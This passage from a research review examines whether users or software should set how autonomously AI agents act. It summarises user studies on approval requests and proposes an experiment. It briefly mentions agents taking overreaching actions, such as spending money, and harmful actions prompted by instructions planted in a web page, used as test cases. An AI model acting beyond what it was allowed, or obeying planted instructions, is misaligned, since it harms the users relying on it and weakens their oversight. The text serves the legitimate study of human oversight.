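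The closest agent study is Yan's. People who wrote their own rules blocked about 14.5 percentage points fewer overreaching actions than people whose requests a model filtered. This gap was no longer statistically reliable after a strict correction for multiple comparisons, but the gap of about 20 points between writing rules and approving everything was. Neither comparison isolates the effect of writing the rules, because the groups also saw different numbers of requests and made their decisions at different times. The rules covered broad categories such as "spend money", so a user could not decide in advance to allow a requested taxi but forbid a lounge pass.

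In the group-chat experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 68% of people whose agent asked about sensitive messages correctly identified leaks of private information, compared with 62% of those who approved everything and 58% of those whose agent never asked. With about 150 people in each group, chance could easily produce the 6-point gap, and even the 10-point gap is inconclusive. The researchers chose each group's level of autonomy, so the experiment didn't test whether users should set it themselves.

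There appears to be no published study that compares system control and user control of the same agent's autonomy under otherwise equal conditions. It is therefore unknown whether the automation finding that neither is consistently better carries over to agents.

### Does the trigger matter?

A classifier's risk-based trigger is closer to the event trigger in the Swiss experiment than to the more stressful performance trigger. But it works only if the system recognises the risk. Feigh and colleagues warn that an adaptive system that misreads the situation can distract or, at worst, endanger the user.

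In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the sensitivity detector flagged about 320 of 2,250 messages, only 3 of them wrongly. Asking only about flagged messages, rather than every message, would have cut requests by roughly 86%. However, the detector missed 61 messages, about 16% of those that contained sensitive information. People who experienced such misses trusted the agent less, by 0.58 points.

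The general seriousness of a task may not be the best trigger for an approval request. Pochampally and colleagues gave 20 computer-science students five tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that runs on the user's own computer. The students rated their trust in the agent and their wish to approve its actions from 1 to 5. Trust was lowest (3.10) and the wish for approval highest (4.65) when the agent drafted and sent an email to a professor. Checking an assignment before submission had higher stakes but did not produce the same response.

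Pochampally and colleagues describe "delegation regret", in which students disliked that the agent had acted without showing them a preview, even if they considered the result successful. They also suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others. But only one task involved sending anything, so the study can't separate the effects of irreversibility and visibility. In the submission task, the agent checked files but did not submit them, so the comparison is partly between acting and giving advice.

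People don't always want more control over riskier actions. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026) surveyed 126 people, mostly in Germany, about which functions a car's assistant should perform on its own. For most functions, they wanted it only to suggest an action or to wait for approval. On a scale where higher numbers mean more autonomy, weather updates averaged 2.77, overtaking another car 1.48 and starting a film only 0.53. Starting a film is surely less dangerous than overtaking, so people may have wanted to keep control because the choice is personal. A classifier that flags only dangerous actions would miss such cases.

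The user's state could still be a useful trigger. Stähle, Jansen op de Haar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 90 data-analysis systems in *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* and found that their software agents rarely adapted. They suggest letting people tell an agent when they are available, so the agent needn't infer this from sensors. An agent could then save questions for later, or leave risky steps undone while the user is away, as Claude Code already does with the most dangerous deletions.

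Yan suggests that after repeated approvals, the system could also propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient but asking about new ones. This is close to the compromise that Sauer and colleagues proposed. However, someone who had approved the earlier messages without reading them might confirm the new rule just as quickly.

The finding that the trigger matters carries over to agents, at least for how people feel about them. People felt better about an agent that asked only about sensitive messages than one that asked about all of them. We still don't know which trigger best prevents harm, because these studies did not compare a risk-based trigger with one based on the user's state.

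### An experiment that would settle who should be in control

The user studies so far varied several features of agents' autonomy, but not who controlled it while everything else stayed equal.

| Study | People | What differed between versions | Why it leaves the question open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 450 | The agent asked always, about sensitive messages or never | Participants could not change the level |
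| He and colleagues | 248 | How far users took part in planning and execution | Each person had a fixed form of involvement |
| Yan | 113 | Approval of every action, a model's filter or the user's own rules | The number of requests also differed |
| Zhou and colleagues | 48 | Scheduled checkpoints or one check at the end | Nobody placed their own checkpoints |
| Kumar and colleagues | 24 | A plan mode or immediate action | The system never switched the mode |

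A direct test would need to interrupt each group equally often. Otherwise, one group might catch more mistakes only because it received more requests, or because it received fewer and stayed fresher. Researchers could recruit people in threes, randomly assign the three roles, and have everyone supervise the same scripted agent on the same tasks.

1. The first person sets the level of autonomy and can change it at any time. Suppose this produces 14 approval requests.
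2. For the second person, a system chooses when to ask. It ranks the agent's actions by risk and asks about the 14 riskiest.
3. The third person receives the same 14 requests as the first, at the same points, without having chosen the level.

Comparing the first two would show who picks better moments to ask. Comparing the first and third would show whether choosing the level makes people more careful, since both groups would see identical requests. Bailey's yoked groups worked the same way. A real system can't rank actions the agent hasn't proposed yet, so a second version should use a fixed risk threshold chosen to give about the same number of requests.

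If the first person turned off all requests, the other two would get none, and researchers would learn little from that group. This may be uncommon, since people in Yan's experiment mostly chose "ask" for their rules, but Claude Code users often choose looser settings. Researchers could require a minimum number of requests, but this would restrict the control they want to test.

The tasks should include a few harmful actions among many routine ones, as in ordinary use. Some of the harmful actions should be irreversible, and some should come from instructions planted in a web page. Half the groups should watch the agent work, while the other half do something else and return later. Besides workload and confidence, researchers should record how many harmful actions participants stop, how much legitimate work participants block, and whether participants can describe afterwards what the agent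 did.

Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. With 34 to 44 people per group, Yan could estimate differences in blocking to within about 12 percentage points. Halving that margin would take roughly four times as many people, or about 150 in each role and 450 altogether. Studying rarer harmful actions would take more.

If the second person stops the most harmful actions, the system is better at choosing when to ask. If the first person does better than the third, choosing the level helps in itself, which would be a reason to let users set it even where software picks better moments to ask. If all three do about equally badly, who controls the level matters less than what the requests contain, and designers could assign control on other grounds, such as who should answer for the result.
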